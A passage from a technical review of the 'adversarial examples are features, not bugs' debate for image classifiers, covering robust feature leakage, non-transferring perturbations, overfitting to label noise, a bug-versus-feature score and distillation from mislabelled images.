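The attack and shifted-target learning both work only if there are more than 80 weak coordinates. With n weak coordinates, the attacked input scores 0.8 − 0.01n on the original classifier, which is negative only if n is above 80. After shifted-target training, a clean input scores −0.8 + 0.01n, which is positive only if n is above 80.

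The thresholds agree because both calculations multiply a clean input by its attacked version, coordinate by coordinate, and sum the results. The wrong label only changes the sign. So under this learning rule, any perturbation strong enough to fool the old classifier also teaches the new one something true about clean inputs. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, which learn in more complicated ways.

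Random-target training behaves differently when n is small. The score is 0.2 + 0.02n, which is positive even with no weak coordinates because the strong coordinate contributes 0.2. In this noiseless example, that is enough to classify every clean input correctly, so high accuracy after random-target training doesn't prove that the classifier learned any non-robust features.

### Robust feature leakage

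The 0.2 in the example is robust feature leakage. Random labels make the strong coordinate useless, but the perturbation then moves it slightly towards the target in every image. With 50,000 training inputs, chance would move the average in the example by only about 0.0045, so a learner can easily detect a shift of 0.2.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy such traces could support on CIFAR-10. The 2019 definition of a robust feature covered only two classes, so Goh proposed two versions for ten classes:

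- The feature keeps a non-negative correlation with at least one class under any L2 perturbation of size 0.25.
- The feature comes from a model whose prediction stays the same, for at least 80% of test images, under every L2 perturbation of that size.

Goh trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and used its ten outputs, one per class, as the features. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a formula gives the effect of the worst perturbation, and both conditions can be checked exactly without relying on an attack to find that perturbation.

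Goh then trained a linear classifier using only these ten numbers. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target dataset, more than twice chance. Training on the shifted-target dataset instead gave 6.81%, below chance, as we would expect if robust features point to the wrong class. Goh concluded that the random-target result should be interpreted with caution and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the shifted-target accuracy.

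Goh gives the two figures as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%", but the 88% appears to be a mistake. The 44% matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 with shifted targets, but their CIFAR-10 figure for random targets is 63.3%. The 87.9% beside it is for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 non-robust dataset gave 87.68%, which also rounds to 88%, but it was constructed differently. Goh's features and test images came from CIFAR-10, so the right comparison is 23.5% out of 63.3%.

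The correction makes leakage look more important. The robust linear features reach about a quarter of the gain over the 10% chance level, instead of the roughly 17% that the original comparison implies. Goh also calls the figure a weak lower bound, because robust features from a deep network might pick up more. But the figure measures what a classifier could learn from leaked features, and a network with access to stronger non-robust features may not rely much on the leaked ones.

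Engstrom and colleagues replied that leakage was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-target dataset. In their example, a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, and an attack towards the assigned label can make the correlation slightly positive. With swapped labels, the correlation starts at −1, and an attack that small can't make it positive.

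For two classes, a short argument shows that this holds for every robust feature, not just simple ones. The shifted label is −y, so the feature's correlation with it is the average of −y · f(x + δ). For each image, y · f(x + δ) can't fall below the lowest value an attacker can force, and the average of those lowest values is the feature's robust usefulness. So

E[ −y · f(x + δ) ] ≤ −(robust usefulness of f).

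The right-hand side is negative for a robust feature, so no perturbation within the limit can make that feature predict the shifted label, regardless of which model produced the perturbation.

With ten classes the protection is less complete, because some coarse features still help predict the correct label after the labels are shifted. In CIFAR-10's class order, the shift relabels five of the six animal classes as other animals and three of the four vehicle classes as other vehicles. A classifier that could only tell animals from vehicles, and guessed evenly among the labels it had seen for each kind, would score about 16% on the real test set using only that robust feature.

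That is far below 43.7%, and a real classifier would also learn finer robust features that point to the wrong class. Goh's result of 6.81% suggests that these misleading features dominate in practice. But a shifted-target accuracy in the teens would be weak evidence for non-robust features.

### Datasets built with a robust source model

Ilyas and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the standard source model with an adversarially trained one and changed nothing else. Perturbations of this size mostly fail to change the robust model's predictions, so they should add few strong non-robust features of the target class. If the original results came from something else in the procedure, such as the relabelling itself, classifiers trained on the control images should still do well.

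Their accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was much lower, at 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted targets, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% for the standard source model.

The 25.2% is another rough estimate of how much leakage can contribute, and it is close to Goh's 23.5%. Perturbations computed on a robust model should act mainly on robust features, so this dataset probably has more leakage than the original one, where the limited perturbation can act on non-robust features instead. This suggests that leakage explains only a minority of the 63.3%. The estimate is uncertain, however, because the 25.2% was measured at the end of training, and test accuracy declined during training on these datasets.

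To see which association the shifted-target classifiers had learned, Ilyas and colleagues scored them against both the true test labels and test labels shifted in the same way as the training labels. Under the shifted labels, "deer" was the correct answer for an image of a cat.

| Source model for the shifted-target dataset | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
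| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The test images are unperturbed in both cases. A classifier that has learned to label things that look like cats as "deer" does well on the shifted labels, and one that has learned faint patterns typical of each class does well on the true labels. With the robust source model, the classifier mostly learned to match visible objects to the wrong labels. With the standard source model, it mostly learned the faint patterns, even though the visible objects also predicted the training labels.

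Engstrom and colleagues argue from this result that the perturbations add more than a little useful signal. If they added only a little, a classifier should still rely mainly on the visible objects, and it did not. However, about 40% of the standard-source classifier's answers matched neither set of labels, so it had not learned either association especially well.

Whether classifiers rely more on non-robust or robust features also depends on the perturbation. In Nakkiran's replication, the L2 version had an accuracy of 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted labels, a gap of only 5.9 percentage points. In an L-infinity version, accuracy was higher on the shifted labels, at 40.4% compared with 23.7% on the true labels. Accuracy on the true labels was above chance in both versions, which supports the existence of useful non-robust features.

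### Perturbations shared by many images

If leaked robust features drove the random-target result, we might expect perturbations that visibly resemble the target class to teach a classifier more. Park and colleagues compared universal perturbations with ordinary ones, which are computed separately for each image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that pushes a large share of images towards a chosen class when added to them. When magnified, universal perturbations contain recognisable shapes, such as bird heads and the outlines of cars, while ordinary ones look like noise.

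Park and colleagues built a random-target dataset from universal perturbations, which are more recognisable than ordinary ones. They used only images on which the perturbation succeeded, and cut the comparison dataset, made with ordinary perturbations, to a similar size. New classifiers learned much less from the universal perturbations. On ImageNet-M10, at an L2 limit of 6, accuracy was 23.2% with universal perturbations and 74.5% with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 23.3% and 64.3%.

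One possible reason is a lack of variety, because the team reused each universal perturbation for a whole batch of images. Using more distinct perturbations raised accuracy only slightly. The team also varied K, the number of images a single perturbation had to work for. Accuracy was 74.5% at K = 1, 57.1% at K = 2, and about the same or slightly higher at K = 4 and K = 8. It fell to 34.3% at K = 16 and 19.1% at K = 256, the largest value they tried.

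Accuracy had already fallen by K = 16, while clearly recognisable shapes appeared only at around K = 64 and above. Having only half the perturbation size available for each image doesn't explain the drop to 57.1% when two images share a perturbation, because ordinary perturbations with half the limit, 3 instead of 6, gave 76.6%. Much of what a new classifier learns from ordinary perturbations seems to depend on each perturbation being fitted to its own image.

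Since 23% is not far above chance, leakage could account for a large part of the universal result. Park and colleagues tested this with L-infinity perturbations of 8/255. Accuracy was 26.5% with random targets and up to 19.1% with shifted targets, still above the 10% chance level.

They also extended Goh's test to deep networks, as Goh had suggested. They took a network already trained on the original images, kept its next-to-last layer fixed, and trained only a linear classifier on top, using the random-target dataset with universal perturbations.

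| Source of the fixed features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 36.9% |
| Standard model, different random start | 35.0% |
| Standard model, different architecture (VGG16) | 26.4% |
| Robust model | 22.3% |

Robust features alone gave 22.3% accuracy, so substantial robust information leaks into this dataset. Features from a standard model with a different random initialisation gave almost 13 points more, which suggests that the perturbations also contain non-robust information. The advantage was only four points for VGG16 features, so the size of the gap depends on the network.

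Another check used a universal L2 perturbation towards "bird". If it consisted mostly of weak robust features, scaling it up should eventually affect a robust model. Standard models responded more strongly as the team scaled it up, but the robust model did not respond at any scale they tried. Together, these tests indicate that even the most recognisable perturbations contain some non-robust signal, alongside a good deal of leakage. The tests give no direct estimate for ordinary perturbations, where total accuracy is about three times as high.

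### A mixture that also meets the definition

Goh's other comment concerns the definition of a non-robust feature. Goh looked for simple examples in the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, using weighted sums of pixels as features. Goh tested the singular vectors of the data, which are patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. Finely detailed patterns were both less robust and less useful than broad ones, and no individual pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust.

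Goh built such features by combining patterns in two ways. One was to add up all the patterns below some level of robustness, with signs chosen so that each pattern counts towards the class it weakly indicates. This idea comes from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and Goh considers the construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other was a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one, so its usefulness comes entirely from the robust part. Goh argued from this that the definition is flawed, because a classifier could be vulnerable without using any fragile pattern that helps it recognise the class.

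For example, suppose one coordinate equals y and a second coordinate, z, is +0.05 or −0.05 at random, independent of y. The attacker can again change each by 0.2. Let the feature s be y + 10z. For a clean input with y = 1, s is 1.5 or 0.5, so its sign is always right. The attacker can lower the first term by 0.2 and the second by 2, making s −0.7 or −1.7, so its sign is always wrong. Scaled to variance 1, s has a usefulness of about 0.89 and a robust usefulness of about −1.07. By the definition, it is as much a non-robust feature as a weak coordinate in the earlier example.

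Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows this, but replied that the shifted-target experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. The attack would reverse only the fragile, useless part of such a feature. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so the new classifier would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

The averaging rule gives the same answer for the small example. Shifted-target training gives the first coordinate a weight of −0.8 and z a weight of 0.2. A clean input with y = 1 scores −0.8 plus or minus 0.01, so the new classifier is wrong every time. The real classifiers, by contrast, correctly classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images.

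The reply assumes that the new classifier can learn the two parts separately. If it could use only the combined feature s, it would learn the correct relation between s and the class, because the attack would have reversed s along with the label. A network trained from scratch on pixels can separate the parts, but it doesn't have to. Goh saw defining the difference between such mixtures and genuinely useful fragile patterns as an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the field needs a more precise definition.

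## Perturbations that fool one model and teach nothing to another

On the features view, perturbations often transfer because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features. This overlap should also affect how much a new network learns from perturbed images with wrong labels. If the perturbations don't transfer to the new network, it should learn nothing about real photographs from them.

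### Transfer and learning in five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues looked for this link using a standard ResNet-50 as the only source model. They trained five architectures (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50) on the shifted-target dataset built with that model, and measured their accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. They also trained each architecture on the original images and measured how often the source model's perturbations fooled it (the transfer rate). Architectures that reached higher accuracy after training on the shifted-target dataset also had higher transfer rates. Accuracy ranged from roughly 25% to 50%, and transfer rates from roughly 60% to 100%.

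Suppose the source model relies on 100 faint patterns and a second architecture tends to learn 80 of them. A perturbation that reverses all 100 reverses most of what the second network uses, so it will probably fool that network too. If the second architecture trains on the perturbed images, it can learn the same 80 patterns and use them on real photographs. An architecture that picks up only 30 of the patterns would be harder to fool and would learn less from the perturbed images.

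Some transfer could occur simply because the perturbation damages the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that with L-infinity changes of 16/255, many models may fail on the same images without sharing any particular weakness. Ilyas and colleagues used much smaller perturbations. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they also repeated the comparison counting only cases where the second network predicted the attacker's chosen class, which damage alone would rarely cause, and found the same trend.

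Still, this is a correlation across only five architectures, including the source model's own. A stronger test would be to vary how well the perturbations transfer and measure whether learning changes too.

### Building perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran ran such a test. Ordinary targeted PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and that gradient may contain real traits of the class. Airplanes often appear against a blue sky, for example, so pushing a picture of a dog towards "airplane" may make it slightly bluer. To avoid such traits, Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and changed the quantity that the attack minimises to

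L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here f is the attacked model, x′ the perturbed image, t the target class, fᵢ the ten extra models and y the true class. The first term is small when the attacked model classifies the image as "airplane", and the second is small when the other ten still classify it as "dog". Making the dog bluer would lower the first term but raise the second if the other models also associate blue with airplanes. The search therefore favours changes that only the attacked model associates with airplanes.

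Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the search. The table shows how often each network predicted the target class.

| Perturbation | Attacked model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| L2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, Nakkiran's construction | 99.3% | 1.7% |
| L-infinity, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's construction | 98.6% | 0.8% |

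The attack still worked almost as well on the original model, but it rarely transferred to a new one. The search didn't use the new model, so the drop in transfer wasn't guaranteed. Ten networks were apparently enough to represent what another network of the same design would respond to.

### Training on the non-transferring images

Nakkiran next built shifted-target datasets with both methods and trained new classifiers on them. As before, accuracy on the true labels reflects what a classifier learned from the perturbations, and accuracy on the shifted labels reflects what it learned from the visible objects.

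| Training images | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| L2, ordinary PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's construction | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| L-infinity, ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's construction | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Classifiers trained on the non-transferring perturbations mostly learned to give visible objects the wrong labels. The source model puts these images in their assigned classes almost as reliably as it does the PGD images, but the new classifiers learned almost nothing from them about recognising those classes in ordinary photographs.

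The ordinary PGD results are weaker than the original ones, and in the L-infinity version the classifier followed the visible content more than the perturbation. Nakkiran's L2 limit was 2.5 instead of the 0.5 used by Ilyas and colleagues, and the attack took 10 steps of length 0.5 instead of 100 steps of length 0.1. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 2.5 changes each pixel value by 11 or 12 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with about two in the original experiment. The L-infinity attack had a limit of 8/255 and also took 10 steps. The network was a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50. With so many differences, it's hard to tell why accuracy on the true labels fell from 43.7% to 33.2% in the L2 version.

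The basic effect doesn't seem to depend on careful tuning, though. Nakkiran was sceptical at first but found the effect easy to reproduce under many variants of the procedure, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

One possible objection to Nakkiran's result is that the extra loss term, besides removing traits of the target class, also rewards faint patterns of the original class. Training with shifted targets would then teach the model to associate those patterns with the wrong label, which could push accuracy below chance even if some useful information about the target class remained.

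Random targets avoid this problem because the original class is then unrelated to the label. Crawford and colleagues built both kinds of dataset with Nakkiran's method. Training on random targets gave 11.3% accuracy on real test images, and training on shifted targets gave 7.8%, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD. Since 11.3% is barely above chance, the perturbations must contain very little useful information about the target class. The 11.3% is also far below the 23.5% that Goh obtained from leaked robust features on ordinary random-target images, so the method seems to suppress most of that leakage too.

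### How a perturbation can fool without teaching

A variant of the earlier linear example has one strong coordinate equal to the label y and 200 other coordinates that are always zero in natural data. The attacked model gives the strong coordinate a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, left over from its random starting point. These leftover weights have no effect on the model's output for natural inputs, so training does not correct them.

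An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.2 lowers the score of an input with y = 1 from 1 to

0.8 − 200 × 0.1 × 0.2 = −3.2,

and the model gives the wrong answer. A second model has leftover weights of the same size but with different random signs, so the 200 small changes mostly cancel. Its score is centred at 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.28, and it almost always answers correctly.

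If a new classifier trains on the attacked inputs with shifted labels, the averaging rule gives it a weight of −0.8 on the strong coordinate and ±0.2 on the others. On a clean input, the others are zero again, so only the −0.8 weight affects the output and the classifier gives the shifted label every time. This matches the pattern in Nakkiran's results, where the new classifiers did badly on true labels and well on shifted ones.

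### The reply from the original team

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples are features. Their claim was that models will stay vulnerable even after bugs are fixed, as long as they also rely on useful non-robust features. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this, because training on the ordinary PGD images still gave accuracy above chance on the true labels.

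Engstrom and colleagues also added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of five architectures. The dataset had very low transfer and very low accuracy, and it fell close to the existing trend line. They took this as further evidence that perturbations transfer because they alter features that generalise.

Nakkiran's dataset is also evidence against another explanation of the 2019 results, that a new classifier simply reconstructs the source model from a large number of its answers. The labels in Nakkiran's dataset also agree with the source model's answers, but a classifier trained on them does not recover that model's behaviour on real images. Agreement with the source model is therefore not enough, and the kind of perturbation matters.

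### Fragility from mislabelled black and white images

Nakkiran also gave an example in which a network becomes fragile even though the data has no fragile direction. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones at CIFAR-10 size. White pixels have the value +1 and black pixels −1, with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each, and 10% of the images are mislabelled.

Adding up all the pixel values and checking the sign solves this task robustly. White pixels lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so an attacker who changes each one by less than 0.9 cannot make any of them negative. Nakkiran instead trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. An attacker could then flip its answer on almost every test image by changing each pixel value by only 0.01.

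Both kinds of noise are needed. The network has no exceptions to fit without wrong labels, and if there were no pixel noise, all white images would be identical, so no classifier could give some of them a different label. With both, the network can fit the labels of about 1,000 training images only by memorising their particular noise, which forces its output to change steeply over short distances. Stopping training after one pass through the data, before the network had memorised the exceptions, gave a robust classifier.

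The 2019 definition of a non-robust feature does not handle this case well. The overfitted network's output would count as a useful non-robust feature because it predicts the class of clean images and reverses under a tiny change. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because any robust feature has a fragile counterpart that matches it on all natural data.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) had already argued that any method that fits noisy labels exactly must have adversarial examples almost everywhere once it has enough data. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise finds that fitting noise can make a model very fragile even when the true function is robust.

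Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version with an explicit number of training images. Take a region containing a share p of all natural inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. Let q be the share of wrong labels. If a classifier fits every label in a training set of size

m ≥ (8N / pq) · log(2N / r),

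then with probability at least 1 − r, an attacker with limit ε can cause an error on at least a quarter of p. With that much data, enough of the densely populated balls contain a mislabelled training image. Any other image in the same ball is within ε of it, and the classifier has learned to give the wrong answer there. The proof doesn't depend on the type of classifier or how it was trained.

But N grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. For MNIST digits at an L-infinity limit of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, while experiments show the effect with 50,000. For Nakkiran's squares, covering the noise around the white images at ε = 0.01 takes 20 balls per pixel value, or 20³⁰⁷² in all, but Nakkiran used 10,000 images.

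The theorem can't be improved much without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal found a case where a classifier can memorise exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. So the ResNet-18's fragility must also come from how such networks fit exceptions.

The squares show that overfitting can produce bugs, but not how much of a CIFAR-10 classifier's fragility comes from overfitting. Paleka and Sanyal's experiments suggest that human labelling mistakes do less harm than the same number of random ones, so an example with 10% random errors may exaggerate the effect.

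### Measuring the mix of bugs and features

Crawford and colleagues call a successful perturbation a bug if it works without adding or removing predictive features of the data. Nakkiran showed that a deliberate search can find bugs, and Crawford and colleagues asked how often an ordinary attack produces one. They estimate whether a perturbation is a bug from how it affects other models.

For each attacked network, they trained four copies with the same architecture and settings but different random starting points. They averaged the class probabilities from the four copies, once for the original image x and once for the perturbed image x′. The score is

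JSΔ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / D

where f̃ is the averaged output. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two lists of probabilities lie from their common average and is zero when they are identical. The divisor D is the typical distance between two unmodified images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack reached. A score near 1 means that the copies see as large a change as between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that they hardly notice the perturbation, which suggests a bug.

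The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10. The attacks used targeted 100-step PGD with an L-infinity limit.

| Limit | Standard model: accuracy under attack | Standard model: score below 0.10 | Adversarially trained model: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained model: score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
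| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

On the standard model, most successful attacks at 1/255 look like bugs, and almost none do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features, and that gradient attacks switch to features once the perturbation limit is large enough. With adversarial training, the switch happens at much larger perturbations. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the share of successful attacks on a standard model that look like bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

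These are shares of successful attacks, and most attacks fail at 1/255. As a share of all test images, apparent bugs on the standard model increase from around 20% at 1/255 to more than 35% at 3/255, then decline.

The bugs still exist at 8/255, because any perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Nakkiran's method found non-transferring perturbations at 8/255 with a 98.6% success rate. The low share of bugs among PGD's results therefore reflects what PGD tends to return when it has room to keep lowering the loss, and is weak evidence of how many bugs the model has.

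The share also depends on the cutoff. At 1/255, it is 64.3% for scores below 0.10 but only 23.1% for scores below 0.01. A low score may not always mean a bug. Such a small attack succeeds most easily on images the model already classified with low confidence. On those images, a slight change to a real feature could change the model's decision while barely changing its copies' probabilities.

### Flips, crops and sharp minima

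Crawford and colleagues checked their interpretation with data augmentation. Their networks were trained on images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which encourages them to learn features that survive such changes. A perturbation that uses these features should survive them too.

They made targeted perturbations with a limit of 16/255, using ordinary PGD and Nakkiran's method, and then applied the random changes to the perturbed images. The attacked model still gave the target class for 95.1% of the PGD images. For the non-transferring images made with Nakkiran's method, it gave the target class for only 3.9% and returned to the original class for 85.7%. The limit is large, but image damage can't easily explain the PGD result because the model kept giving one particular wrong class.

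This sensitivity to small changes led the team to plot the loss for the target class as they moved a few of the perturbed images in two random directions. Around a bug, the loss had a sharp minimum, so a small step in almost any direction undid the attack. Around perturbations that altered features, the loss was about as smooth as around natural images.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method related to this kind of sharpness. Adversarial training perturbs the images, whereas SAM perturbs the model's parameters w and minimises the worst loss nearby:

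minimise over w: E[ max over small changes e of L(w + e, x, y) ]

Earlier researchers found that SAM gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering standard accuracy, and suggested that it makes models learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues found instead that SAM gives this robustness by reducing the share of successful attacks that score below 0.10. At 1/255, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced that share from 64.3% to 27.8%. On SVHN at 3/255, accuracy under attack rose from 47.7% to 64.0% and the share fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

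They then measured how large a perturbation must be to change the features themselves. The search used gradients from the four copies, so it could not exploit quirks of the attacked model. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size needed was 0.38 for both the standard and the SAM model, and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. So SAM appears to remove many bugs but leave the non-robust features as fragile as before. This supports treating bugs and non-robust features as separate weaknesses, since a training method can reduce one without affecting the other.

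### Does agreement between models mark a feature of the data?

The score rests on the assumption that a perturbation has changed a feature of the data if retrained copies of the model react to it. Crawford and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that networks of the same design, especially convolutional ones, reach similar decision boundaries from different random starts. They accept that the assumption may fail when training runs vary a lot, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

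Copies of a model can agree for reasons other than useful features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. For example, seven classes in a two-dimensional layer cannot all have directions at right angles to one another, so evidence for one class also changes the scores of others. The team calls this interference. An attacker can combine small changes to the evidence for several classes so that their side effects add up to a wrong answer.

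In the artificial task, each input contains separate evidence for every class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This makes it possible to check that a perturbation hasn't changed the correct label. With as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attack attempts failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and they transferred better between networks that had arranged their classes similarly. Only 5% transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated and the arrangements varied, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

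Such a perturbation includes some real evidence for the target class, but part of its effect comes from evidence for unrelated classes. Copies of the model with the same arrangement would respond to both kinds of evidence, so we can't use their agreement to tell useful information from shared side effects.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. In vision transformers, a type of image network, the correlation between the predicted interference and the actual attacks was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the correlation to 0.79 without an artificially narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues present interference as one sufficient cause of fragility among several.

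Agreement also depends on which models are compared. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a strong link between transfer and shared pretraining, where detectors start from the same pretrained network. Shared pretraining doesn't affect Crawford and colleagues' figures, because the copies in their experiments started from different random parameters, but it would affect the score for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports weak transfer between a standard and a robust model of the same architecture, and Li and colleagues found that perturbations hardly transfer between models trained with different objectives. The same perturbation could therefore count as a feature or a bug, depending on the comparison models.

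The score could be wrong in either direction. A quirk that every ResNet-50 shares would look like a feature of the data, and a useful pattern that only some training runs pick up would look like a bug. Training a new classifier on the perturbed images tests more directly whether the perturbations contain anything that helps with real photographs. So far, the two tests agree at the extremes. Ordinary PGD images with large perturbation limits pass both, since they fool other models and a classifier trained on them learns something that works on real photographs, while Nakkiran's images fail both. Sorting ordinary PGD images by score and training a separate classifier on each group would show whether the tests also agree for intermediate scores.

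## Learning from wrong labels without any perturbation

In the 2019 datasets, nearly every label matched the source model's prediction for the perturbed image. Wallace found that a new classifier could learn from a trained model's mistakes even on unperturbed photographs, and therefore argued that the central experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is an indirect form of distillation.

### What distillation passes on

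Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it to compress a large network, or the average of several, into one small enough to deploy. The teacher gives a probability for every class, including the wrong ones, and these probabilities contain information that a single label lacks. For example, one handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another has the reverse, which shows that the first looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7.

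Probabilities this small barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them with a "temperature" T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and qᵢ is the resulting probability. Raising T from 1 to 20 replaces every ratio between two probabilities with its twentieth root. In the example, the probability of a 3 rises from a millionth of the probability of a 2 to half of it, and the probability of a 7 rises from a billionth of it to about 35% of it.

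On the MNIST digits, a small network (the student) made 146 test errors after ordinary training. It made 74 when it also learned to match the output probabilities of a larger network (the teacher), which made 67. In a further experiment, the student's training images included no 3s. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 test 3s, and 98.6% of them after its bias towards answering "3" was raised to the value that worked best on the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

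So a student can learn about a class from images that don't belong to it. Wallace went further and kept only the teacher's top prediction, without the probabilities.

### Three demonstrations

For the main demonstration, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the data), which gave 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace used this model to relabel all 50,000 training images and discarded every image it labelled correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18, trained from random initial weights on these alone for 50 epochs, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

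A half-trained network's mistakes follow patterns, and many probably confuse similar classes. But broad similarity can't explain the whole result, because a classifier that told animals from vehicles perfectly and guessed evenly within each group would score only 20%. The classifier trained on the mislabelled photographs must have learned finer distinctions.

In the second demonstration, a small network was trained on 32 random points in a unit square, each randomly assigned to one of two classes, and fitted all 32. Wallace moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate to make the network change its answers, then trained a new network on the moved points with the wrong labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Guessing would do at least as well only about 1% of the time. The new network's decision boundary loosely resembled the first network's.

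Since the labels were random, no classifier could beat chance on new points from the same source. The new network recovered what the first network had memorised from its training set. Of the demonstrations, this one is the hardest to explain in terms of useful features. It is also very different from CIFAR-10, because a few dozen points can trace much of a boundary in two dimensions but not in 3,072.

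The last demonstration used images from a different task. A network with 99.1% accuracy on MNIST digits labelled the training images of FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The labels make no sense to a person, since a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing images to match the statistics of MNIST.

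Other researchers have found similar effects. *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* (2019) reports promising results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 when students learn from a teacher's outputs on unrelated images. *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) goes further, distilling a 1,000-class classifier using altered copies of a single image. The method needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights or architecture.

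### The reply: features, not weights

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the experiments but disputed what the word "distillation" explains. It could mean that the new model ends up with parameters similar to the old model's. They ruled this out because the 2019 results hold across architectures, and a VGG-16's parameters do not correspond one to one with those of a ResNet-50.

Later evidence supports them. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 images perturbed with a ResNet-18 and labelled with their adversarial classes. The table shows the test accuracy of five architectures trained on these images with the adversarial labels and with the original labels.

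| New classifier | Adversarial labels | Original labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.98% | 6.25% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.55% | 7.16% |
| GoogLeNet | 77.72% | 7.03% |
| VGG19 | 74.95% | 10.98% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.33% | 6.11% |

The ResNet-18 beat the DenseNet by less than half a point. Its advantage should have been large if the images mainly carried information about one network's parameters. The right-hand column is also striking, because a person would call those labels correct. The classifiers apparently learned to associate the perturbations with the original labels, and so assign the wrong labels to the natural patterns that the perturbations imitate.

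Distillation can also mean that the new model learns to use the same features as the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was their hypothesis. In their view, even ordinary training distils features from the people who labelled the photographs. They gave the example of a moderately accurate model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It labels a horse on grass "frog", and a new model trained on that mistake learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

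Suppose, for example, that there are two classes, and each image has a colour that matches its class 80% of the time and a shape that matches 90% of the time, independently. The teacher uses only colour, so it is right on 80% of images. If we keep only the 20% it gets wrong, labelled with the teacher's predictions, colour agrees with the label every time and shape agrees only 10% of the time.

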